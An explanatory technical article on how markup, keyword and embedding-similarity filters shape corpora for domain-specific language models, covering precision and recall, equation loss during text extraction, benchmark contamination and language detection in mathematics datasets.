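# How keyword, markup and embedding-similarity filters shape what a domain-specific language model can generalise to

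## What a domain filter does to a training corpus

A domain filter is a rule or model that keeps or drops a document depending on whether it seems to belong to a chosen subject. Developers run these filters over very large collections of web pages to gather training text for language models that specialise in fields such as mathematics, astronomy or medicine. Working out what every page means would be impractical, so the filter checks for a domain marker, an observable sign of the subject. The marker may be a command from LaTeX (the typesetting code mathematicians use for formulas), a term from a list, or a score for similarity to example texts.

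The marker a filter looks for never matches the subject exactly. A filter that looks for LaTeX can miss a school worksheet full of mathematics and keep a blog post that quotes one formula in passing. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in its training text, so the filter's mistakes change what the model learns from. How much they harm the model depends partly on how developers train it.

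### From scratch, by continued pretraining, or by fine-tuning

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and learns only what its corpus can teach it. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on 237 billion tokens. Problems with solutions made up 46% of the mixture, synthetic textbook-style material 19% and filtered web pages 35%. They kept the web pages for variety of language and style, so that the model would understand problems in different wordings. After further training, the model scored 94% on the 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, level with models many times its size. Outside mathematics, it may misread a request and answer a superficially similar mathematical question. The narrow corpus may not be the only cause, because the developers also gave the model little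 training in following instructions.

Continued pretraining trains a general model further on domain text, still by next-token prediction. The model has already learned ordinary language from its general corpus, along with a good deal about subjects that the filter excludes. Some developers also mix general text into the domain training, a practice called replay, to help the model keep that knowledge.

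In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) compared continued pretraining with training from scratch on a corpus of bug reports, forum posts and similar writing. They trained twelve models both ways, on 3.3 billion tokens each. Continued pretraining raised the average score on software-engineering tasks by 1.5 points over the original models, though most of the gains were too inconsistent across tasks to count as decisive. Models trained from scratch scored on average 9.4 points below the originals on these tasks and 9.8 points below on tests of general language. The largest from-scratch runs used about 12 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Limite 1B received, so the result mainly concerns small token budgets.

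Results differ in medicine, where *The Word and the Way* (2026) compares German models and finds that those trained from scratch often did better at classifying texts. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recounts the argument made by the developers of PubMedBERT, an earlier biomedical model, that a general model's vocabulary fits medical text badly and so holds back continued pretraining. Whichever approach works better, a gap in the domain corpus should do the most harm to a model trained from scratch, because no earlier corpus can fill it.

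Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of examples, usually conversations or question-answer pairs. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes pretraining as the source of general linguistic competence and the later stages as a way to sharpen performance, add capabilities or steer behaviour. Developers also filter fine-tuning data, but they can inspect a small set far more closely than a web archive.

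### Why the filter has to be cheap

Most open training corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts mathematics at less than 0.5% of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection sorted 111 trillion tokens of English web text by subject and assigned 0.86 trillion, or about 0.8%, to mathematics. The share depends on what a team counts as mathematics, but by either estimate a developer who wants mathematical text must discard more than 99% of the text.

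In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian search company Yandex reports that running an eight-billion-parameter classifier over its whole corpus to find web pages rich in facts would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Its engineers instead built a cascade in which filters that need less compute discard most pages, so the large classifier processes only about 5% of the corpus. The cascade keeps roughly 95% of the relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the compute.

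The usual low-compute filter is fastText, a classifier that scores a page from its words and short word sequences and can process billions of pages. It learns from a seed set of example documents that show what to look for. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a fastText model trained to imitate slower neural classifiers, which made labelling its web data faster. Similarity selection also starts from a seed set, but it keeps the documents whose embeddings are closest to those of the seed documents. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together.

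A smaller classifier can reject useful documents even when its summary scores are close to a larger one's. Yandex found that classifiers with half a billion and eight billion parameters got similar classification scores but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the larger one ranked highest to the training data gave the most consistent benchmark gains, and the smaller one had been rejecting some of them.

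### Precision, recall and the base rate

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it keeps that belong to the subject, and its recall is the share of all documents on the subject that it keeps. Both depend on what counts as belonging. In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) counted theorems, proofs, and questions with answers as mathematical, along with pages in physics, biology or finance that contain mathematical formulas. They favoured recall over precision, preferring to let in a few good pages from outside mathematics rather than lose relevant ones.

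When a subject is rare, even an accurate filter produces a surprisingly impure corpus. Take 1,000,000 pages, of which 10,000 are mathematical. A filter with 90% recall keeps 9,000 of those. If it wrongly keeps just 1% of the remaining 990,000 pages, it lets in 9,900 bad ones. The corpus then holds 18,900 pages and the precision is 48%. Varying the inputs shows what drives the result:

| Mathematical pages per million | Other pages wrongly kept | Good pages kept | Bad pages kept | Precision |
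|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |

Reaching 90% precision requires a tenfold cut in wrongly kept pages. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, where attempts to raise the recall of a fast classifier drastically reduced its precision.

A second pass gives much higher precision because it starts from a pool that is already 48% mathematical. With the same error rates, it would keep 8,100 mathematical pages and 99 others, a precision of nearly 99%, while overall recall would fall to 81%. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on LaTeX commands, a page of computer code that wrongly passes one will probably pass the other.

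The base rate also explains why precision figures from one project do not apply to another. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports 90% precision, with 90–95% recall of good documents, for a set of general quality rules that kept 87% of 39 billion documents. Most of that pool was acceptable before filtering. The same precision is harder to reach with a subject filter when 1% or less of the pool is on topic.

### What the model trains on instead

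Precision and recall are single numbers for the whole corpus. To see what happens to each kind of text, let p(x) be the distribution of available text, that is, the probability of drawing document x from the full collection. Let s(x) be the chance that the filter keeps x. The model then trains on a different distribution:

q(x) = p(x) s(x) / Z

A filter that keeps document x with probability s(x) changes the document's probability from p(x) to p(x)s(x)/Z. Z is the sum of p(x)s(x) over all documents, which is the share of the collection that the filter keeps, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This follows from Bayes' rule, and Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) use a rearranged form in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* to study biased samples. Whatever makes s(x) small for a genre makes that genre rare in training. Most filters are fixed rules that either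 keep a page or drop it, so s(x) is 1 or 0, and the useful quantity for a genre is the share of its pages that the filter keeps.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of all mathematical text contains LaTeX and 40% is plain prose with ordinary numerals. A filter keeps 90% of the LaTeX pages and 15% of the plain ones. Then Z, the fraction of mathematical text kept, is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, and the kept text is 90% LaTeX and 10% plain. Plain mathematics has fallen to a quarter of its natural share. Precision is perfect because every kept page is mathematical, and the recall of 60% doesn't show which pages were lost. The loss shows up in coverage, which is how many of the subject's kinds of text (levels, genres, languages, notations) are present in the kept corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) provides one way to examine this, a tool that labels web pages by topic and format so that developers can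 compare the mix before and after filtering.

Part of the skew can be corrected. According to Cortes and colleagues, weighting each kept example by Z/s(x) recovers the original distribution if every text has a non-zero chance of selection and those chances are known. In the illustration, a developer would give each plain page a weight of 4 and each LaTeX page a weight of two-thirds. Large training runs already repeat some sources more than others. Reflection's run, for example, passed over its science and mathematics text 2.11 times on average and its multilingual web text only 0.71 times. But repetition cannot restore a genre for which s(x) is zero, and it cannot make the surviving 15% of plain pages typical of the rest, because those pages may be the ones that happened to contain a stray formula.

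### Missing text, poor text and uniform text

A filter can limit a model by removing relevant text, keeping poor text, or keeping only one kind of text, and each fault needs a different remedy.

s(x) covers the whole pipeline, and text is often missing for reasons unrelated to the domain filter. Many pipelines begin with general rules against garbled pages, and one such rule drops any page on which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters. CuraWeb's developers found that this rule discards pages full of formulas, and lowered the threshold to 26%. As a test, Reflection applied a standard set of such rules to the mathematics, code and science pages in its finished web data. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all. Changing the filters cannot recover text that developers never collected. Yandex searched for pages that answered its factual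 test questions and found that 41% were absent from its raw collection, while its filters had removed another 24%.

Poor text can come from pages on the right subject as well as from pages kept by mistake. A wrong solution to an algebra problem is still mathematics, so it counts as a success when precision is measured. Prignano and colleagues therefore had a language model check random samples from each source for logical or mathematical errors. When a question had a reference answer, the model solved it again and compared the results. The researchers used the error rates to decide which sources to include, because checking every document was impractical.

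Uniform text is harder to notice because each document may be fine by itself. The uniformity often comes from the seed set. *AboutMe* (2024) reports that classifiers trained to prefer pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia give high scores to news and media sites, so a filter meant to select for quality partly selects for topic. Format can become uniform in the same way. Yandex added automatically generated questions and answers to its training data, and the answers about people's ages always included a birth date. Its engineers warned that a model trained on such pairs might answer a question about age with a birth year.

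### Why low perplexity does not show transfer

Developers often judge a specialised model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. *TuneAhead* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which N is the number of tokens and P the probability that the model assigns to each token given those before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training lowers perplexity on text drawn from the filtered distribution q(x), so a low value on held-out pages that passed the same filter confirms that training worked. It carries little information about text that the filter made rare. Transfer, meaning better performance on tasks or text that differ from the training corpus, needs a separate test.

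The usual tests for mathematics are GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K has about 8,500 multi-step word problems that a bright middle-school pupil can solve. MATH has 12,500 competition problems, each with a worked solution. Strong models now do well on both (Yandex's base model gets 91% on a 500-problem subset of MATH), but the tests are still useful for comparing small models and the corpora they were trained on.

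Paster and colleagues found that lower perplexity on mathematical text does not always come with better problem-solving. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 14.7 billion tokens each, one from The Pile, a general mixture, and another from ProofPile, which consists largely of research papers, textbooks and mathematical reference sites. The ProofPile model had lower perplexity in all seven subject areas of the MATH dataset, for example 1.48 against 1.68 in precalculus. Yet both models solved 2.81% of the easy algebra problems in MATH, and the ProofPile model did slightly worse on a set of arithmetic word problems, at 8.0% against 9.8%. Differences are hard to detect when scores are this low. ProofPile also contains text from MATH itself, which may account for some of its advantage in perplexity. A model trained on the team's own web corpus beat the Pile model on both perplexity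 and problem-solving, so the two can improve together.

Progress on one set of problems does not guarantee progress on another. Prignano and colleagues briefly trained their base model further on their best data, which is rich in worked reasoning. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, where the model reasoned before answering, rose from 73.4% to 81.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, without that reasoning step, fell from 80.5% to 63.5%. They suspect the drop comes from the MATH-style examples in the prompt, to which the retrained model seems more sensitive. If so, the model's arithmetic had not got worse.

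Training that improves a model on domain text can also make it worse on other text. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) reports that LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters, greatly improved results on the training domain, but on two of three models it worsened perplexity on other text, by 4.1% and 19.4%.

Yandex ranked several model configurations by loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and by average benchmark score. When it measured loss on held-out training documents, the two rankings agreed only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87–94% on validation sets that the engineers had selected as more relevant to the benchmarks, though some of that improvement comes from the selection.

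Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, point out that perplexity is a crude measure because it averages over all tokens, whether or not they concern the subject. They instead tested how highly a model ranks the correct technical term where a sentence calls for one. Models trained on neighbouring subjects did better on this test, while perplexity gave no reliable signal. This matters for a model such as AstroLLaMA, which was adapted to astronomy using research paper abstracts, because a model can lower its perplexity on abstracts by learning their usual wording.

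## Filters that look for LaTeX and other mathematical markup

Web pages about mathematics often contain markup for displaying formulas, which is the simplest marker of the domain. A rule that searches each page for a few strings needs no seed set or training and takes little computation, even on billions of pages. In 2022 and 2023, three teams built mathematics corpora with such rules. The rules differ in which strings they require and in whether they search a page's original code or the text left after clean-up. Both choices affect which mathematics ends up in the corpus.

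### Three markup rules

Google made the mathematics model Minerva by continuing to pretrain its general model, PaLM. For the web part of the training data, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022) collected pages whose raw HTML (the code that a server sends to a browser) contained either `<math` or `MathJax-Element-`. The first string opens a formula in MathML, a markup language for equations on web pages. The second is a label that MathJax, a widely used script that turns LaTeX into typeset formulas in the reader's browser, attaches to the formulas it has drawn.

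A page that matched one of the strings could still lose its formulas. The team extracted formulas from script tags containing LaTeX or AsciiMath (a simpler keyboard notation) and from the LaTeX annotations that accompany some MathML formulas. About 80% of the pages had one or the other. The rest generally had only MathML without annotations, which the team discarded. English pages alone came to 17.5 billion tokens, nearly half of Minerva's training mixture.

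Paster and colleagues wanted an open equivalent of that corpus and worked from Common Crawl. Their prefilter, which decides whether a page deserves full processing, has three steps:

1. It searches the HTML for ten strings. These include `mathjax`, `<math`, `class="tex"`, the name of the style file for KaTeX (a script similar to MathJax), and parts of the addresses of services that turn LaTeX into pictures.
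2. If none of these appears, it searches the page's text for a backslash command and then for any of the 100 most common LaTeX symbols.
3. If that fails too, a classifier called MathScore judges the page from its words, and the page survives only with a score above 0.8.

The filter passed less than 1% of Common Crawl's documents, and the team concedes that it may be too aggressive. The estimates in the previous section support this concern. If mathematics makes up 0.5–0.8% of web text, a filter that passes under 1% of pages can have high recall only if most of what it passes is mathematical, and rules this crude are unlikely to be that precise. The comparison is rough because one figure counts documents and the other counts text. The team had the resources to run its pipeline only once, so it could not test looser settings. The finished corpus contains 6.3 million documents.

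Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *MathPile* from papers, textbooks, encyclopedia entries and web pages. They took the web pages from SlimPajama, an existing collection of cleaned text, rather than from the original HTML. They computed which terms were most characteristic of a set of textbooks and picked 11 common LaTeX commands from that list. A page counted as mathematical if it contained any of the 11 commands together with `$$`, the LaTeX sign that opens and closes a formula set on its own line. They required both because `$$` alone is unreliable. The rule found 72,137 documents in SlimPajama's Common Crawl portion and 4,307 in its portion from C4, another cleaned web corpus, for a total of 633 million tokens.

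SlimPajama has 627 billion tokens. Even if only half of them came from web pages, a 0.8% share would imply about 2.5 billion tokens of mathematics, four times what the rule found. The rule probably missed some of the mathematics because it requires `$$`, while authors usually put short formulas inside a sentence, between single dollar signs or other delimiters. In the corpus that Paster and colleagues built, about half of the documents have MathJax formulas within a line of text, and only 23% have them on a line of their own.

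The rule also favours long documents, which are more likely to contain the required strings. The web pages in MathPile average about 8,200 tokens, compared with roughly 2,300 for documents in OpenWebMath. A short forum answer with only one inline formula fails the test even if its mathematics is valid.

### Why the marker is unreliable in raw HTML

The author of a typical mathematics page types LaTeX between dollar signs and adds a line of code that loads MathJax. When a reader opens the page, MathJax finds the dollar signs, draws the formulas and inserts new elements and `MathJax-Element-` labels into the page. Common Crawl stores the page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, so its copy has the dollar signs but not the labels.

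Paster and colleagues discovered this when they applied Minerva's extraction rules to Common Crawl and found extremely few of the expected tags. They suspect that Google's copies of web pages record the result after the scripts have run. Their counts of how formulas appear in OpenWebMath fit that explanation:

| How formulas appear in the page | Share of OpenWebMath documents |
|---|---|
| LaTeX between MathJax delimiters, within a line | 50.3% |
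| LaTeX between MathJax delimiters, on its own line | 23.4% |
| Images with LaTeX in their address or description | 7.0% |
| Elements of the class `math-container` | 3.9% |
| MathML code | 3.3% |
| LaTeX annotations inside MathML | 2.4% |
| LaTeX in script tags | 1.0% |
| No formula found | 8.6% |

A document can fall into several rows, and the table leaves out a few rarer formats. Script tags and annotations, the two formats that covered about 80% of Minerva's pages, appear in at most 3.4% of these documents. A developer who ran Minerva's extraction rules on Common Crawl would therefore lose most formulas without any error message.

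Finding formulas between delimiters takes some guesswork. It can be hard to tell whether a page uses MathJax, because a site can load the script from inside another file or under a different name. Page authors can also choose their own delimiters, so the team wrote rules that read each page's MathJax settings. The dollar sign causes the most trouble because most MathJax pages use it as a delimiter, yet most dollar signs on the web have nothing to do with formulas. On a page that lists two prices, a simple extractor would treat the text between the two dollar signs as an equation. When the team could not find the script, it looked for common LaTeX commands between the dollar signs, or used MathScore to judge whether the page was about mathematics. Both tests can fail on a page that has equations but little mathematical vocabulary around them.

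Filters can also miss mathematics displayed as images. Some blogging plugins send LaTeX to a server that returns an image, and the code survives only in the image's URL or alt text. Paster and colleagues recover formulas from both places. A teacher's photograph of a worked solution has no LaTeX in either, so its mathematics is lost from a text corpus.

The researchers looked for formats they had overlooked by sampling Common Crawl, selecting pages that contained `\frac` (the LaTeX command for a fraction), and examining those in which their extractor found no formula. They added rules and repeated the check until they were confident they had covered the main formats. The check misses pages that don't use LaTeX, because they don't contain `\frac`.

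### How text extraction removes equations

Before a page becomes training text, an extraction program separates the main text from code, menus and advertisements. Developers designed the common extractors for ordinary prose. According to Paster and colleagues, jusText, which supplied text for The Pile, removed text so aggressively that it discarded sections containing mathematics. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *MegaMath* that Trafilatura, another popular extractor, discards every `<math>` element. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add that extractors often miss formulas inside sentences, which changes what the sentences mean. "The function increases if x > 0" can become "The function increases if" or "The function increases".

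The damage from losing equations depends on when the domain filter runs. A rule that searches extracted text, as MathPile's does, cannot match a page whose formulas are already gone. SlimPajama inherits its text from general-purpose pipelines, and C4's was particularly likely to discard pages with LaTeX. Paster and colleagues note that C4's developers removed pages containing certain characters. One was the curly bracket, which the developers treated as a sign of computer code and which nearly every LaTeX fraction contains. This may be why the C4 portion of SlimPajama yielded only 4,307 mathematical documents.

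A rule that searches raw HTML avoids that problem but can lose the page later. Paster and colleagues point out that badly extracted text tends to fail the filters that follow, since a page with broken formulas looks unlike good mathematical writing. The corpus then looks clean even though whole websites are missing because the extractor could not read their formulas. After extraction, their own pipeline required a MathScore above 0.17 for pages with recognised LaTeX and 0.8 for pages without, so a page whose equations the extractor missed had to meet a much stricter standard. The pipeline's chance of keeping a page, s(x) from the previous section, therefore depends on the website's typesetting software as well as on its mathematics.

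Paster and colleagues advise developers to tune extraction on a varied set of pages before they add any filter.

### Recovering the notation

MegaMath drops the search for mathematical tags, which it describes as too aggressive. Instead, it rewrites the formulas in each page's HTML before an extractor can discard them. It first converts MathML and KaTeX formulas to LaTeX, then HTML superscripts and subscripts, so that x² written with a superscript tag becomes a LaTeX power. Finally, it replaces mathematical Unicode characters, such as ≤ or ∑, with the matching LaTeX commands. A fast extractor and a fastText classifier then reduce the collection to likely mathematical pages. MegaMath repeats the conversion on those pages with Trafilatura, an extractor that is slower but removes more clutter.

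Zhou and colleagues tested the conversion by further training TinyLlama, a general model with about one billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from a single 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 11.2% to 22.0% with text from ordinary Trafilatura, or to 23.8% with text from Trafilatura with the conversion. About six-sevenths of the improvement therefore came without the recovered formulas.

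This suggests that the words of a mathematical page have considerable value by themselves, at least for these tests. Four of the five consist of word problems, which need little notation. Ordinary Trafilatura also discards only some formulas, because it removes `<math>` elements, while most formulas in OpenWebMath are LaTeX between delimiters, which an extractor can treat as ordinary text. The experiment therefore measures how losing some of the notation affects results on tests that mostly don't require it.

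To build Nemotron-CC-Math, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues opened each page in Lynx, a browser that displays web pages as plain text. Lynx does not run scripts, so it leaves LaTeX between dollar signs as the author typed it, and it keeps the layout of symbols and computer code. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, then removed menus and repeated headers, rewrote every formula in consistent LaTeX and corrected typing errors. It replaces the long list of hand-written rules that Paster and colleagues needed, and it can handle formats that nobody anticipated.

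To compare the results, the team took 100 pages that appear in four corpora and asked another language model to grade each version from 0 to 3:

| Corpus | Mathematics preserved | Faithful to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| FineMath | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| OpenWebMath | 2.28 | 2.59 |

FineMath is an open mathematics corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. MegaMath, the fourth corpus, preserved mathematics least well, scoring 1.85. Cleaning with a language model improved the formulas but made the text less faithful to the original, which the team attributes to Phi-4 compressing or rewriting details. The comparison is probably biased towards Nemotron-CC-Math, because the grader used Lynx's output as the original. Any formula Lynx lost could not count against a corpus built from that output.

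Rewriting may also introduce repetition. In a premium part of MegaMath that a language model had refined, the researchers found documents that repeat a few sentences about an online integral calculator, or about finding an angle, for several pages. They did not establish whether the repetition came from the original pages or from the refining model.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built Nemotron-CC-Math by gathering web addresses from OpenWebMath, MegaMath and two other corpora, rather than filtering Common Crawl again. They then fetched the original HTML for 230 million pages. This better extraction can recover a page with its formulas intact if at least one of the four corpora included it, but it can't recover pages that all four missed.

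### What markup rules miss

Plenty of mathematics contains no markup. One of the example problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues showed to Minerva during testing asks how many times someone must lift two 15-pound weights to match the total from lifting two 20-pound weights 12 times. The question uses only words and ordinary numerals, while its worked solution uses LaTeX. A page with the solution would pass a search for LaTeX commands, but a worksheet of fifty such questions would not, unless its website loaded MathJax.

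Markup filters also miss readable formulas written as plain text, such as "x^2 + 3x = 10" or "√2 ≤ 1.5", because they contain no tag or LaTeX command for a rule to match. MegaMath converts notation to LaTeX partly to handle such pages, since Unicode symbols and HTML superscripts are common ways to write mathematics without it. This conversion helps a filter only if it happens before the filter runs.

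Filters that look for mathematical markup probably miss much of school mathematics, because a lot of it is arithmetic in words and much of the rest needs only a few symbols. Zhou and colleagues state that filtering by HTML tags misses many relevant documents, but they do not report how many of these are school pages. The lists of websites in two of the corpora provide indirect evidence. In OpenWebMath, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange supplies 18% of documents, followed by physics and mathematics forums. In Nemotron-CC-Math, which combines several filters, the second-largest source is Jiskha, a homework-help board, with 5.3% of documents. Jiskha is not among OpenWebMath's twenty largest sources, so it must supply less than about 0.5% of that corpus. NRICH, a collection of problems for schools, and Purplemath, which teaches algebra, are also in the top twenty for Nemotron-CC-Math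 but not for OpenWebMath.

Markup is only one possible cause of that difference. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also scored pages with a classifier that favours middle-school and high-school material, and they drew on more Common Crawl snapshots. OpenWebMath does contain some school mathematics, and Socratic, another homework site, supplies 2.1% of its documents. School material can pass the filter when its website uses formula software that the filter recognises or when its vocabulary is mathematical enough for MathScore, so the corpus over-represents homework sites with such software.

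The third step of the prefilter reduces this problem. Paster and colleagues found no extractable formula in 8.6% of their final documents. Some of these documents probably passed the filter because they contained a marker whose formulas the extractor could not read, and others because of their MathScore. Minerva's and MathPile's web rules had no such fallback.

### What markup rules let in

A website's template often loads MathJax on every page, whether or not the page contains a formula. A user's profile on a mathematics forum then matches `mathjax` just as a proof does. To deal with this, Paster and colleagues manually inspected the longest documents and the websites that contributed the most pages or characters, and blocked sites that were of low quality or clearly not mathematical. They also removed user profile pages, search results and sites that host abstracts of papers.

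Checking the largest sources by hand is efficient because the top 100 websites account for 46% of OpenWebMath's characters. The other 54% comes from about 131,000 sites, few of which anyone examined. Some material of the kind the team meant to remove also seems to have stayed in. The twenty largest sources include zbMATH, a database of abstracts and reviews of mathematical papers, with about 92,000 documents, and GameDev.net, a forum for game developers, with about 51,000. The forum's presence does not prove an error, since some of its pages may well discuss geometry or physics.

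The team surveyed 100,000 documents by grouping them by embedding similarity and having a language model label each group's subject. About 12% of the documents fell outside mathematics, physics, statistics, chemistry, economics and computer science, which gives an estimate of the overall impurity. The team warns that the labels may be wrong and that a group can contain documents on other subjects.

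A filter that looks for LaTeX pages with worked problems will also tend to collect benchmark questions, because the test problems in MATH are written in LaTeX and copies circulate on forums and in competition archives. Wang and colleagues compared every line of OpenWebMath with the lines of standard test questions and found at least 195 matches with MATH and 65 with the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Their own corpus had 23 and 2 matches, respectively, before they removed them.

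Many of the 195 matches repeat the same question. Even if all were different, they would cover about 4% of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set, so they could inflate a score by only a few points. But the method detects only lines that match exactly, so it misses a forum post that changes a space or a variable name. A small gain on MATH after training on such a corpus is therefore weak evidence of transfer. Zhou and colleagues later removed about 0.01% of MegaMath's documents because they shared a run of 13 words or symbols with one of 12 benchmarks.

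### English pages that a language detector rejects

Most pipelines keep only one language, which they identify with a fastText classifier that gives each document a probability. They usually keep a page as English if its score exceeds 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that this rule rejected a considerable number of English documents because they contained so many mathematical symbols. The classifier's training data came from encyclopedia entries, news and translated sentences, where strings of symbols are rare.

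They lowered the threshold to 0.1 for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and to 0.3 for research papers. They used no threshold for textbooks or for ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, because they had checked by hand that the text was in English. For web pages from Common Crawl, they kept the standard threshold of 0.5. This was sensible to the extent that web pages are more likely to be in another language, but it can wrongly exclude English pages with many formulas and few words, such as lists of identities or worked solutions with little commentary.

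An ordinary article can score close to the limit. One of the paper's sample documents, an English Wikipedia entry on inner automorphisms, a topic in algebra, is written in full sentences with a few formulas, and the detector gives it 0.72. A forum discussion about teaching fractions scores about 0.96. MegaMath required 0.65 for every web page, stricter than the setting that had caused trouble for MathPile, and does not report how many English pages this removed.

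A markup filter favours pages with many symbols, which a language detector is more likely to reject. Applying both therefore leaves mathematics with enough notation to pass the markup filter and enough prose to pass the language detector.

### Training on broken LaTeX

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of training a model on damaged notation. They had converted Wikipedia's mathematics articles with a program called html2text, and later noticed that it mangled the formulas. In an article on Abhyankar's inequality, for example, it wrote the name of a group, A, three times in a row, first as a plain letter, then as LaTeX code wrapped in a formatting command, then as a plain letter again. A different extraction program correctly wrote the letter once, between dollar signs.

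They continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, on each version of the articles. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.38 | 10.08 | 47.27 |
| Wikipedia with broken LaTeX | 47.15 | 8.58 | 46.81 |
| Wikipedia with correct LaTeX | 49.96 | 9.96 | 53.63 |

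The model did worse than the original on five of six tests with broken LaTeX, and better on five of six with correct LaTeX. The exception with correct LaTeX was MATH, the test that uses the most notation, where the model scored 9.96, practically the same as the original's 10.08. Correct formulas prevented a loss there but didn't produce a gain. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test, even broken LaTeX raised the score, from 27.95 to 31.88, and correct LaTeX raised it to 35.43. The gap between broken and correct LaTeX was largest on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, where the scores were 21.00 and 28.97.

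The team did not repeat the runs or report error margins, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The model's MATH score fell to 4.48 when it trained on the full set of Wikipedia articles before cleaning and deduplication. Those articles also had broken formulas. Cleaning and deduplication therefore raised the score by about four points, and repairing the formulas added another 1.4. The broken text was roughly a quarter longer than the correct text, probably because of the repeated formulas, so some of the harm may have come from the repetition.

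## Filters that count keywords

Mathematics is unusual in having its own markup. A web page about galaxies, contract law or heart disease uses the same HTML as any other page, so a filter for those subjects has to use the words. The simplest such filter keeps a page if it contains at least k terms from a list, where k is often one or two. Like a search for markup, this takes little computation.

Developers also use the rule to remove a subject from a corpus. They flag any page with k or more listed terms, then drop it or examine it further. Wrong matches add irrelevant text when developers are collecting pages on a subject, but can lose them good text about other subjects when they are removing one.

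### Building the list

Experts can write the keyword list themselves. To collect text for a cybersecurity model at Cisco, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) curated about 800 terms and acronyms (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*). King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, found that people perform "exceedingly poorly" at choosing keywords to select documents, although most think it easy because they search the web every day. One likely reason is that a web search only has to find a few good pages, while a filter has to find nearly all of them, and the person who wrote the list never sees the ones it missed.

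Word statistics depend less on anyone's memory. A common measure is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which gives a high score to terms that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere:

score = (occurrences of the term / words in the text) × ln(N / n)

TF-IDF scores a term by multiplying its share of the words in a document by ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the term. Suppose a 1,000-word astronomy article uses "redshift" 5 times and "mass" 10 times, and that "redshift" appears in 1 reference document in 10,000 and "mass" in 1 in 10. Then "redshift" scores 0.005 × 9.2 = 0.046 and "mass" scores 0.010 × 2.3 = 0.023, so "redshift" ranks higher although the article uses it half as often. "The" scores close to zero because almost every document contains it.

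Sharma and colleagues built the vocabulary for their test of technical terms from word statistics on research abstracts. They joined words that often occur together into phrases of two to seven words, then deleted common words, general academic terms such as "framework" and expressions of quantity such as "significant". They aimed for 300 terms per field, and lists of 150 or 450 gave consistent results. They used the terms to test models, so their results are little evidence of whether a list drawn from abstracts would find a newspaper article or a school page in the same field.

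A language model can also read sample documents and pick out the terms. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this method to filter out biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, read 15,231 research papers one at a time and list technical terms that would be rare outside science. They told it to leave out words that had become common during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". The model then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they compared these papers with general biology papers and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the first set.

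The final list has 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes "coronaviruses", although the prompt had excluded "coronavirus", and "bioinformatics", the name of a field. The 40% test is also less strict than it sounds, because general papers outnumber target papers by nearly four to one in the team's training data. If the test counts papers in those proportions, a term passes once it is about 2.6 times as common in target papers as in general ones.

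### How many terms are enough

Kassianik and colleagues first counted a document as relevant if it contained at least one listed term. This gave high recall but let in many irrelevant documents. They replaced the list with a small neural classifier, which did significantly better on a held-out test set. Their crawler followed a page's links only if the page passed the relevance filter, so when the filter wrongly rejected a page, the crawler could also miss the pages it linked to.

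O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at two or more terms. One sentence in the paper reads "more than two", but the *Deep Ignorance* summary from EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, also gives two or more. Of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training corpus, 91.58% fell below the threshold and stayed in without further review.

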